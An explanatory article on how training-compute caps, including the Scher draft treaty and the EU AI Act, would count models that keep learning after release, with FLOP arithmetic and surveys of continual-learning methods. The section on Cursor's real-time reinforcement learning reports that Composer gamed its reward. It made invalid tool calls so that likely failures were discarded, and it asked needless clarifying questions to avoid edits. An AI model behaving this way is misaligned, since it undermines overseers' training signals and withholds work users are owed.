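# Counting training compute for AI models that keep learning after deployment

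## What does a training-compute cap count, and why does it assume that training ends?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers have proposed such caps because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because computation is much easier to measure than capability. A cap only works if the total number of operations becomes final at some point. For most AI models, that has happened when the developer stopped training the model and released it. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, its total grows for as long as the learning continues.

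### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that predicts what follows a piece of text. The prediction depends on billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It measures the error in the network's predictions, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This process runs over trillions of tokens. Developers can save the weights at any point as a checkpoint, and for most purposes the last checkpoint is the model.

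Pre-training is the first large run, in which the network learns general patterns by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. All later training is post-training, such as showing the model examples of good answers, or letting it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. In a 2025 post written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI put pre-training at 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Post-training's share has since grown. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, and admit that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

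Inference means running the finished model to produce output. It uses the model's weights but ordinarily doesn't change them. A chatbot that answers a million people in a day performs an enormous amount of computation but ends the day with the same weights.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. Training compute is a total, though people often confuse it with a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024; a different work with the same main title) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. If the chip runs for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in total, and a cap limits this kind of total.

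### The cap and its three limits

A training-compute cap requires a developer to stop training when it reaches the limit. Most rules about training compute are less strict. They are reporting thresholds, which a developer may cross if it takes on extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to notify the government above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute.

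The cap that serves as the yardstick here comes from a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China enforce three limits:

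- Above 10^24 FLOP, a ban on any training run.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, a ban on post-training runs. This limit is aimed at models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Many of those exceed 10^24 already and have publicly available weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a duty to report the run in advance, obtain written approval from inspectors and accept monitoring.

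Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach that level and about two years to reach 10^24. The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

This is a proposal, not law. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet and that readers should treat the numbers as guesses. The proposal is useful as a yardstick because it sets specific limits, which let us calculate when a model that keeps learning would reach them.

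### Why compute stands in for capability

Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what the trained system can do than limit its training compute, but that no one can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the same reason for compute thresholds in domestic law, adding that capabilities are sometimes discovered only once a system is in use. A developer can, however, estimate training compute before the run begins, and Heim and Koessler point out that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A compute limit is also hard to evade, because using less compute generally makes the model worse.

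Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it has been getting rougher. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that probably started from GPT-4o and received additional training in reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, while the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That share is an informed guess, because OpenAI has not published the figures, and part of the gain comes from letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Still, the comparison strongly suggests that some kinds of training add more capability per FLOP than others.

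Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, and should generally not determine by itself which restrictions finally apply. A cap uses compute to make that final decision. Scher and colleagues accept this for want of a better measure, and propose keeping the proxy useful by restricting research into more efficient algorithms, which by their figures cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Counting mistakes are therefore more serious under a cap, where they halt a lawful model or let a forbidden one through, than under a reporting threshold, where they result in an unnecessary or missing form.

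### Counting the operations

For the neural networks behind today's language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time the developer uses it. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. N excludes the other weights because they do no arithmetic for that token.

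The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already counted this way and multiplied by three to allow for the backward pass, in which the computer traces the error back through the network.

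Why three? *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, sets out the steps for a single layer. Suppose the layer holds n weights in a matrix W and turns an input x into an output y = xWᵀ. This costs 2n operations. On the way back the computer starts from ∂L/∂y, which expresses how the error L changes with the layer's output, and needs two things from it:

- The effect of the layer's input on the error, ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W, which the layer before needs in order to do its own calculation. This costs another 2n.
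- The effect of each weight on the error, ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx, which determines how far each weight should move. This also costs 2n.

So the backward pass costs 4n, the whole cycle 6n, and adding up over all layers and all tokens gives 6ND.

The derivation also covers training in which the developer freezes most of the weights and trains only a small added set, a case that matters for models that learn after release. The frozen weights skip the last of these calculations, so Erben and colleagues count 4 operations per token for each frozen weight and 6 for each trained one. Training a tiny adapter on top of a large model therefore saves about a third of the arithmetic per token, far less than the adapter's size would suggest.

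The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly the part of the attention mechanism (the component that relates tokens to one another) that grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation. This gap of about 6% is small compared with the factor of ten between limits. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) use the same formula for dense models and allow estimates to be off by up to 30%.

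Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training takes three times as much compute per token. One common kind of post-training combines the two: the model being trained and a frozen earlier version of it both process the same D tokens of answers, for a total of 6ND + 2ND FLOP. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues calculate that this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for 150 million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

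Now take a model with 32 billion active parameters. Each training token costs 6 × 32 billion, or 1.92 × 10^11 FLOP. If the developer pre-trains it on 15.5 trillion tokens (an assumed figure, though a realistic one for a large model), the total is

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is three times what the Scher draft allows, and about what Scher and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025. Once in service, the model spends 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP on each token it reads or writes. It would match its own training bill after some 46 trillion tokens, and none of that would touch the cap, because the weights stay as they were.

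The same arithmetic turns each limit into an amount of text:

| Limit in the Scher draft | What happens above it | Training tokens needed to reach it (32 billion active parameters, all trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring | about 52 billion |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training banned | about 520 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training banned | about 5.2 trillion |

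### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Anyone who knows D can do this calculation, and D can be known because training, as mostly practised, ends. Developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data, reserve the chips, and train the model. For the largest models, training usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers then freeze the weights, evaluate the frozen model for capabilities and dangerous behaviour, and deploy it as many identical copies.

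The approval procedure in the Scher draft fits this order closely. The developer hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP before the run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body may ask for checkpoints during the run, as well as the final trained model, and may order a pause if it sees something worrying. The procedure needs a run with a beginning and an end, and it benefits from freezing the weights between training and deployment. The FLOP estimate can become a final figure. The test results still apply to the product, since the deployed weights are the ones the evaluators examined. A thousand copies need no more accounting than one, because they all share a single training history.

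Post-training made it harder to say when training ends even before anyone worried about models learning from users. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the same model is fine-tuned again and again, often by other companies, and measuring compute afresh each time would be impractical. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, instead counted all computation that directly updates the final model's weights. They also warned that continuous training makes the idea of a separate "training run" increasingly ambiguous. The problem has stayed manageable because networks that learn new things tend to lose old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models remain largely static.

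Suppose that the weakness goes away, and that the provider of the 32-billion model trains all its weights on one billion tokens of user conversations every day, with a single pass over each token. A day's learning then takes 1.92 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the lowest limit in the Scher draft. If each day counts as a separate training run, the provider never has to report anything. If all the days count as one run, the total passes 10^22 FLOP in the eighth week, 10^23 in the second year and 10^24 after a little over fourteen years, although the provider does the same amount of training every day. Training has no last day on which to add up the total, and by June the provider is no longer using the weights that evaluators tested in January.

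To apply a cap to such a model, a regulator has to decide whether to count each update immediately, at fixed intervals, or when the provider releases a new version. If many copies learn separately from different users, the regulator also has to decide whether to add their compute together or keep a separate total for each copy. Whether recurring updates should count at all is also an open question, because they would eventually bring the total to any fixed limit, even if they taught the model little more than recent news.

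## How do deployed models keep learning, and which methods change their weights?

Companies describe many AI products as learning from their users, but some of those products never change their model's weights. This difference determines whether the learning counts toward a training-compute cap, because the cap doesn't count inference. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, an online guide for people who build such systems, suggests asking which part of the system could change whenever a learning gain is reported. The table sorts six methods by the part that can change.

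| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, retrieval and long context | Text supplied to the model; no weights | Until someone deletes the text | The user, or software around the model |
| Periodic new versions | Usually all weights | Until the next version, which often builds on it | The developer |
| Frequent updates to one shared model | All weights | A few hours, then the next update builds on it | The developer's automated pipeline |
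| Adapters | A small added set of weights | As long as the customer keeps the adapter | The customer or the provider |
| Test-time training | Some weights inside the model | Often a single task | The arrival of new text |
| Memory consolidation | Fast-changing weights, plus new weights in slower parts of the model | Indefinitely | A schedule |

Any method that alters a network's existing weights can increase its error on old examples while reducing it on new ones, because the same weights hold both old and new knowledge. AI Engineer describes an early experiment in which a network learned addition facts involving the number one and then facts involving two. Learning the twos badly disrupted its answers about the ones, even though those answers were still valid. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and many of the methods below are designed to limit it.

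### Notes, retrieval and long context

The simplest way to make a model appear to learn is to control what goes into its context window, which holds the only text the model can take into account: the current conversation and anything the provider adds to it. Software saves some text, such as a summary of a conversation, and when the user returns, it places the parts that look relevant ahead of the new question. The model's weights do not change.

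The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists the common ways deployed models keep learning through their context. Retrieval systems search a store of documents and insert matching passages into the context. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude condense past conversations into a profile and add it to each new one. Coding agents load a file of project instructions at the start of each session, and when a long task fills the context window, the software compresses hours of work into a few thousand tokens. Some developers also train models to manage their own context, but they do so before release.

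This takes a forward pass, which uses 2 operations per active parameter for each token. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, reading a 10,000-token profile would take 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP. If a million users each start one conversation a day, just reading the profiles takes 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP a day. That is more than three times the daily training compute in that example, and none of it counts toward the cap.

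Telling a chatbot that it did well also doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. A memory feature may store the remark, but only as text.

The *Overhang* essay makes a plausible case that, with longer windows and better retrieval, learning from context will be enough for any practical purpose. It also gives a reason to doubt this, which is that learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights might form new ones. That is a conjecture, but the question matters for compute caps because, if notes turn out to be enough, models will improve after deployment without using any training compute that could be capped.

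### Periodic new versions trained on user data

In periodic retraining, the developer collects conversations and ratings over weeks or months and filters them. It then loads a saved checkpoint, trains it on the new material, tests the result and releases it as a new version. The developer still trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys each version in that order, and each version has a definite total for training compute.

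The total depends partly on how the developer guards against forgetting. One way is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data. Each replayed token costs the usual 6 operations per active parameter, so a developer who adds one old token for every new one (an assumed ratio) doubles the compute. Another way, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

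L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)²

Here θ_k is the current value of weight k and θ*_k is its value before the new training. F_k estimates how much the earlier abilities depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for changes to important weights, so training tends to change the others instead. Once the developer has the estimates F_k, the penalty takes only a few operations per weight at each update and needs no extra tokens. Two providers could therefore train their models on the same user data and report training compute totals that differ by a factor of two.

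According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, most providers release a new model only every few months. But product names don't reliably show when the weights change. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI announced an improvement to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and kept the model's name. A provider can make such an improvement by retraining the weights or by rewriting the instructions given to the model, and an outsider can't tell which from the name.

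### Frequent updates to one shared model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the clearest account of a commercial model that learns from its users throughout the day. The company started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next action, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

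Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when the odds are good enough and otherwise shows nothing. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of the chance to jump elsewhere in the code.

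To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. The average E is taken over the current model's actions. Once Cursor changes the weights, the data it has collected describe the previous model's actions, so it has to deploy the new model to users to collect more. Frequent deployment is therefore part of the training method. For Tab, one round of deploying a checkpoint and collecting data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

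The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

Cursor then applied a similar approach to Composer, a larger model that works as an agent: it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer well, but it reproduces the person giving the instructions much less well, which is why Cursor wanted data from real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

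1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint and records how users respond to it.
2. Its software gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates an adjustment for all the model's weights and applies it.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark of software engineering tasks, to find out whether anything has become significantly worse.
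5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day. Users don't start the updates, and everyone using that version gets the same updated model.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5, a version from 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Each training token therefore takes as much compute as in the earlier example. The total compute counted for a year of such cycles depends on the accounting rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer has the model generate attempts purely for training, which takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token. When the model learns from real use, customers have already paid for the attempts, so a developer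 could reasonably count the compute used to generate them as inference rather than training.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but useful for a product with heavy traffic. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them, so outsiders can't calculate the gain per FLOP.

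Training on live traffic also produced behaviour that Cursor did not want. At first, its pipeline discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward function didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the rate of editing had fallen, and changed the reward function. Both behaviours developed during routine training, with no product launch to prompt a regulator who had tested an earlier checkpoint to test the model again.

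Composer learns only partly this way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training of an existing model, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer* product page lists the company's own additional training and reinforcement learning as 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. That percentage describes how Cursor built the model, not the share of compute spent after release.

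### Adapters for one user or one firm

A provider that wants a model to learn different things for different customers can leave the main weights alone and train a small addition for each customer. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the main model holds a matrix W with d rows and d columns, and the provider adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

A is a d × r matrix and B is an r × d matrix, where r is much smaller than d. With d = 8,192 and r = 16 (assumed sizes), W contains about 67 million weights and the adapter contains 262,144, about 0.4% as many. The customer or provider supplies examples, and the training system backpropagates the error through the frozen model but updates only A and B. The provider stores A and B and loads them whenever that customer sends a request.

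The saving is mostly in storage, since training an adapter cuts the arithmetic per token by only about a third.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. In a 2023 study cited by AI Engineer, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data, and the models then did worse on tests for harmful responses. These were single rounds of training, so they don't show what many rounds would do.

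Serving costs have held back personal weights. Providers save money by processing many users' requests together through one set of weights, and the *Overhang* essay warns that separate weights for each user disrupt this, though small adapters do so less than full copies. The essay therefore predicts that weight-based learning will first be used where a provider can calculate updates offline and share them among many users. The most interesting possibility, according to the essay, is that firms might pay for a model continually trained on their own code, documents and messages. Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether these would be adapters or complete models. Either way, each customer's model would become a fork with its own training history.

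### Test-time training

In test-time training, the model's weights change while it reads its input. The method grew out of a problem with long documents. Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the compute per token rises as the text gets longer. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues limit attention to the last 8,000 tokens and store older material in the model's weights.

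The model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each token from those before it. The system measures the error, as in pre-training, and takes one gradient step:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (average gradient of the error over batch i)

where η sets the size of the step. The model reads the next batch with the new weights, so a document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. If the answer is long, the model's own output triggers further updates, one for each full batch. No person starts any of them.

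Tandon and colleagues update only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the last quarter of the model's blocks. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, which consists of two or so large matrices that hold much of what the model knows. The researchers also add a second MLP to each block they update, and this one never changes, to preserve knowledge from pre-training.

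Reading takes roughly 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters. The backward pass covers only the last quarter of the network, so at 4 operations per weight it adds at most N. Each token therefore takes up to 3N operations, which is 1.5 times as many as plain reading and half as many as ordinary training. This estimate assumes blocks of equal size and ignores attention. Before release, the developer also has to use compute to prepare the starting weights by simulating such updates on many training texts and minimising the error that remains after them, which requires taking gradients of gradients.

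Tandon and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, their model ran 2.7 times faster than a comparable model with full attention. A company might therefore adopt test-time training just to make long documents cheaper to process, without intending to build a model that keeps learning.

Updating every weight would be much less attractive, because the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the text it has read and reuses them for each new token. Changing all the weights makes these results obsolete, so the system must process the whole text again. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one such step over a text of T tokens takes about as much compute as generating 1.2 × T tokens, or about 120,000 tokens for a text of 100,000. It proposes changing only the weights that produce the queries, which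 attention uses to look things up, so that the stored keys and values stay valid.

Titans, a design from Google Research, confines weight changes to a separate memory network. According to the *Overhang* essay, the system measures how surprising an input is by the size of the learning signal it produces, and more surprising inputs change the memory's weights more. Older content gradually decays. The largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million parameters.

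Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, do without gradient steps when the model is in use. Their system reads the prompt once and records what goes into certain MLP matrices (X) and what ought to come out (Y), the target being derived from the model's internal state at the next token. It then solves directly for the change ΔW that brings the outputs closest to the targets while staying small:

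ΔW = (Y − WX) Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes ΔW smaller. The system adds a multiple of ΔW to W, generates the answer and then restores the original weights. On LongBench-v2, a test with questions about long documents, this method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.6 points.

### Memory consolidation

A model usually loses what it picks up from its context when the session ends. Memory consolidation tries to move some of it into weights that last. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Nested Learning, an earlier Google design that replaces each fixed MLP with a chain of MLPs that change at different speeds. If one MLP changes every 1,000 steps of input and the next every 10,000, the faster one changes ten times for each change in the slower one, and each time it may lose something worth keeping.

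Their system therefore pauses before each change to a fast block. During this "sleep" the model takes in little or no outside data and goes through three steps:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank set of weights, much like an adapter, to the slower block. The model as it was acts as a teacher. The student is the same model with the pending update and the new weights in place. Training adjusts only the new weights until the student reproduces the teacher's outputs.
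3. The system applies the pending update, clears the low-rank weights left in the fast block by earlier sleeps, and switches on the new ones in the slower block.

A schedule starts the process, and the training data come from the model itself. For each token the student learns from, generating it takes 2N operations, the teacher's check takes another 2N, and the student's training pass through mostly frozen weights takes up to 4N. The total is about 8N per token, more than the 6N of ordinary training, even though only a small fraction of the weights changes. This is a calculation from the procedure, and it leaves out the separate reward model that Behrouz and colleagues use to compare the two models' answers.

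In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model generates synthetic training texts about what it has recently learned. The system keeps the most promising texts and a few chosen at random. It fine-tunes a separate instance of the model on each text, then gives the text a reward of 1 if that instance does better on a task and 0 if it doesn't. The system uses these rewards to train the main model to write more useful texts. The loop comes from an earlier method, SEAL, and the SEAL paper warned that repeating it can cause catastrophic forgetting.

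Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They argue that a model of this kind has no clear boundary between training time and test time, only waking and sleeping periods. If they are right, a law can't rely on the end of training for such models, because their design has no such point.

### What companies had deployed by late 2026

Research was well ahead of the products. Behrouz and Mirrokni wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) that large language models "remain largely static" once deployed. Transformer had described the leading laboratories' models in the same terms earlier that year. Google is developing the alternative, so it has some interest in stressing this limitation, but it is also well placed to know about it. Both statements are about models in general and don't rule out quiet retraining by a particular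 company.

Cursor is the documented exception. SpaceX, a much larger company, acquired it in August 2026 (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026), and the editor took the name Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). According to the Composer page in early December, Cursor was still using real-time reinforcement learning, with new checkpoints several times a day, and was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. If they use the same process on that model, frequent updating will no longer be limited to a specialist coding product built on another company's weights.

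Evidence about the Grok chatbot is thinner. *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Basenor, reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 based on user feedback. These could come from weekly training, but they could equally come from new instructions or better search.

### Cases that fit no single method

Temporary weights are a problem for a regulator who wants to count any weight change as training. In the system of Ouyang and colleagues, the weights change for every prompt, but the model is identical before and after. The changes do the same job as the stored keys and values in an ordinary model, which nobody counts as training.

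Requiring a gradient step for an update to count as training would exclude this system, because its new weights come from solving an equation. It might also include models that everyone regards as only running inference. Earlier research, which Tandon and colleagues cite, showed that linear attention, a substitute for standard attention that takes less compute, is mathematically equivalent to a form of test-time training in which each token triggers a gradient step. The same arithmetic would then count as inference or training depending on how an engineer described it.

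The 6ND formula also can't be used to estimate the compute for solving the equation, because there is no backward pass. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, solving it takes, by a rough count, about 4% of the compute used to read the prompt, for each layer that changes.

A provider can change how long a weight update lasts after making it, so duration is an unreliable test too. For example, it could save a customer's temporary weights at the end of a session and load them the next morning. The *Overhang* essay predicts that this will make economic sense at sufficient scale, because saving the weights avoids repeating the work. The learning would last only because the provider kept the weights, since the computation would be the same if it had discarded them.

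During dreaming, Behrouz and colleagues train model instances solely to produce a reward of 0 or 1. The system discards these instances without serving them to anyone, but their results shape the weights of the model that it does serve. Erben and colleagues' rule counts computation that directly updates the final model's weights, and it is arguable whether this training is direct enough to count.

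A method with "sleep" in its name does not necessarily change a model's weights. Behrouz and colleagues mention an earlier proposal, "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses its idle time to summarise past context for the user's next session. This changes no weights, so it belongs with notes and retrieval.

A memory file can also become training data. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model processes a billion tokens of conversation while working for a firm, including a million tokens of notes that it writes (both figures are assumptions). This takes about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, all of it inference. A year later, the provider trains the model on the notes. A single pass takes 1.92 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousandth of what training on the full conversations would have taken. If the regulator counts only the training pass, the provider can cut its training total a thousandfold by having the model summarise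 its experience first. To count the inference that produced the notes as well, the regulator would have to retroactively reclassify a year of ordinary service as training.

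## How much capability does training after release add for the compute it uses?

A provider that cuts its training compute a thousandfold evades a compute cap only if its model still learns more than a thousandth as much. Caps rely on the link between compute and capability, which is fairly dependable for pre-training but much looser for the training that follows. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some runs levelled off until doubling the compute added almost nothing, while others changed a model drastically with less than a hundredth of the compute that would require a report under the Scher draft. None of these experiments used a model deployed to the public, so they are evidence about training methods and only indirectly about products.

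### Diminishing returns on the same problems

The most thorough measurements of gain against compute come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, going repeatedly through a set of about 53,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The share of attempts that succeeded, R, followed a curve that rises and then flattens:

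R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For the longest run A was 0.645, C_mid about 10,900 GPU-hours and B 1.70. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| GPU-hours spent | Share of the possible gain achieved |
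|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The second 50,000 hours used as much compute as the first and added about 5% of the gain. Khatri and colleagues had fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling comes partly from how this kind of training turns rewards into weight changes. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the learning signal for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. Once the model solves a problem every time, all 16 rewards are equal, so the problem has no effect on the weights, even though the model still generates 16 answers of up to 14,000 tokens each. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. A deployed model that trains every day on much the same requests would probably meet the same limit, with its compute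 total growing steadily while its learning slows.

But the curve assumes a fixed model and fixed data. Users bring new problems, which could raise the ceiling, but Khatri and colleagues did not test this. The ceiling also depends on choices that hardly affect the compute. In one set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The starting model matters too. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

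In runs that used fewer attempts per update, scores on problems like the training problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. Measuring progress on a provider's own traffic could therefore overstate how much a model has improved on other tasks.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts carry over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then trained it for another 150 steps. The forecasts held up well for maths but were unreliable for coding and planning. A regulator can therefore use compute to estimate roughly how much a model will improve at the tasks it practises, but compute is much less useful for predicting changes in its other abilities, which is where an unexpected danger would be.

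### Training on one hard problem

Returns look very different when a developer wants one excellent answer. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. The model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and the system updated the adapter once. The system repeated this 50 times and kept the best answer. Each problem cost about $500.

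One of the problems came from a competition to write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip. On an H100, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds and the trained model's took 1,161. The same model with frozen weights also made 25,600 attempts, and its best kernel took 5,390 microseconds. The difference was much smaller on a problem about number sets that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the aim is to prove as low a bound as possible. The trained model reached 0.380876 and the frozen one reached 0.380906, and both beat the previous record of 0.380924. The trained model set no record on a second kernel competition or on one of the inequalities.

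Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 19,000 tokens per attempt, or about 486 million tokens per problem. Generating them takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP if gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters (a figure assumed here). Training the adapter and comparing its answers with those of the original weights brings the total to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The frozen model therefore had the same number of attempts with about a quarter of the compute. More attempts would have helped it a little, though probably not enough to make its kernel almost five times faster.

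At this rate, a developer could train on 500 problems before reaching the Scher draft's reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP. Small amounts of training can therefore produce results on hard technical problems that a frozen model doesn't reach. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) cites AlphaProof, the first AI system to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also used reinforcement learning at test time. The paper notes that there is little theory of how such training helps, so nobody can yet predict from the compute which problems the training will solve.

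### New facts and lost abilities

An update can also make a model worse. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. For each fact, they immediately trained the model on a batch of 64 paraphrases, much as a deployed model might learn from a single user's correction. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions unrelated to the new facts.

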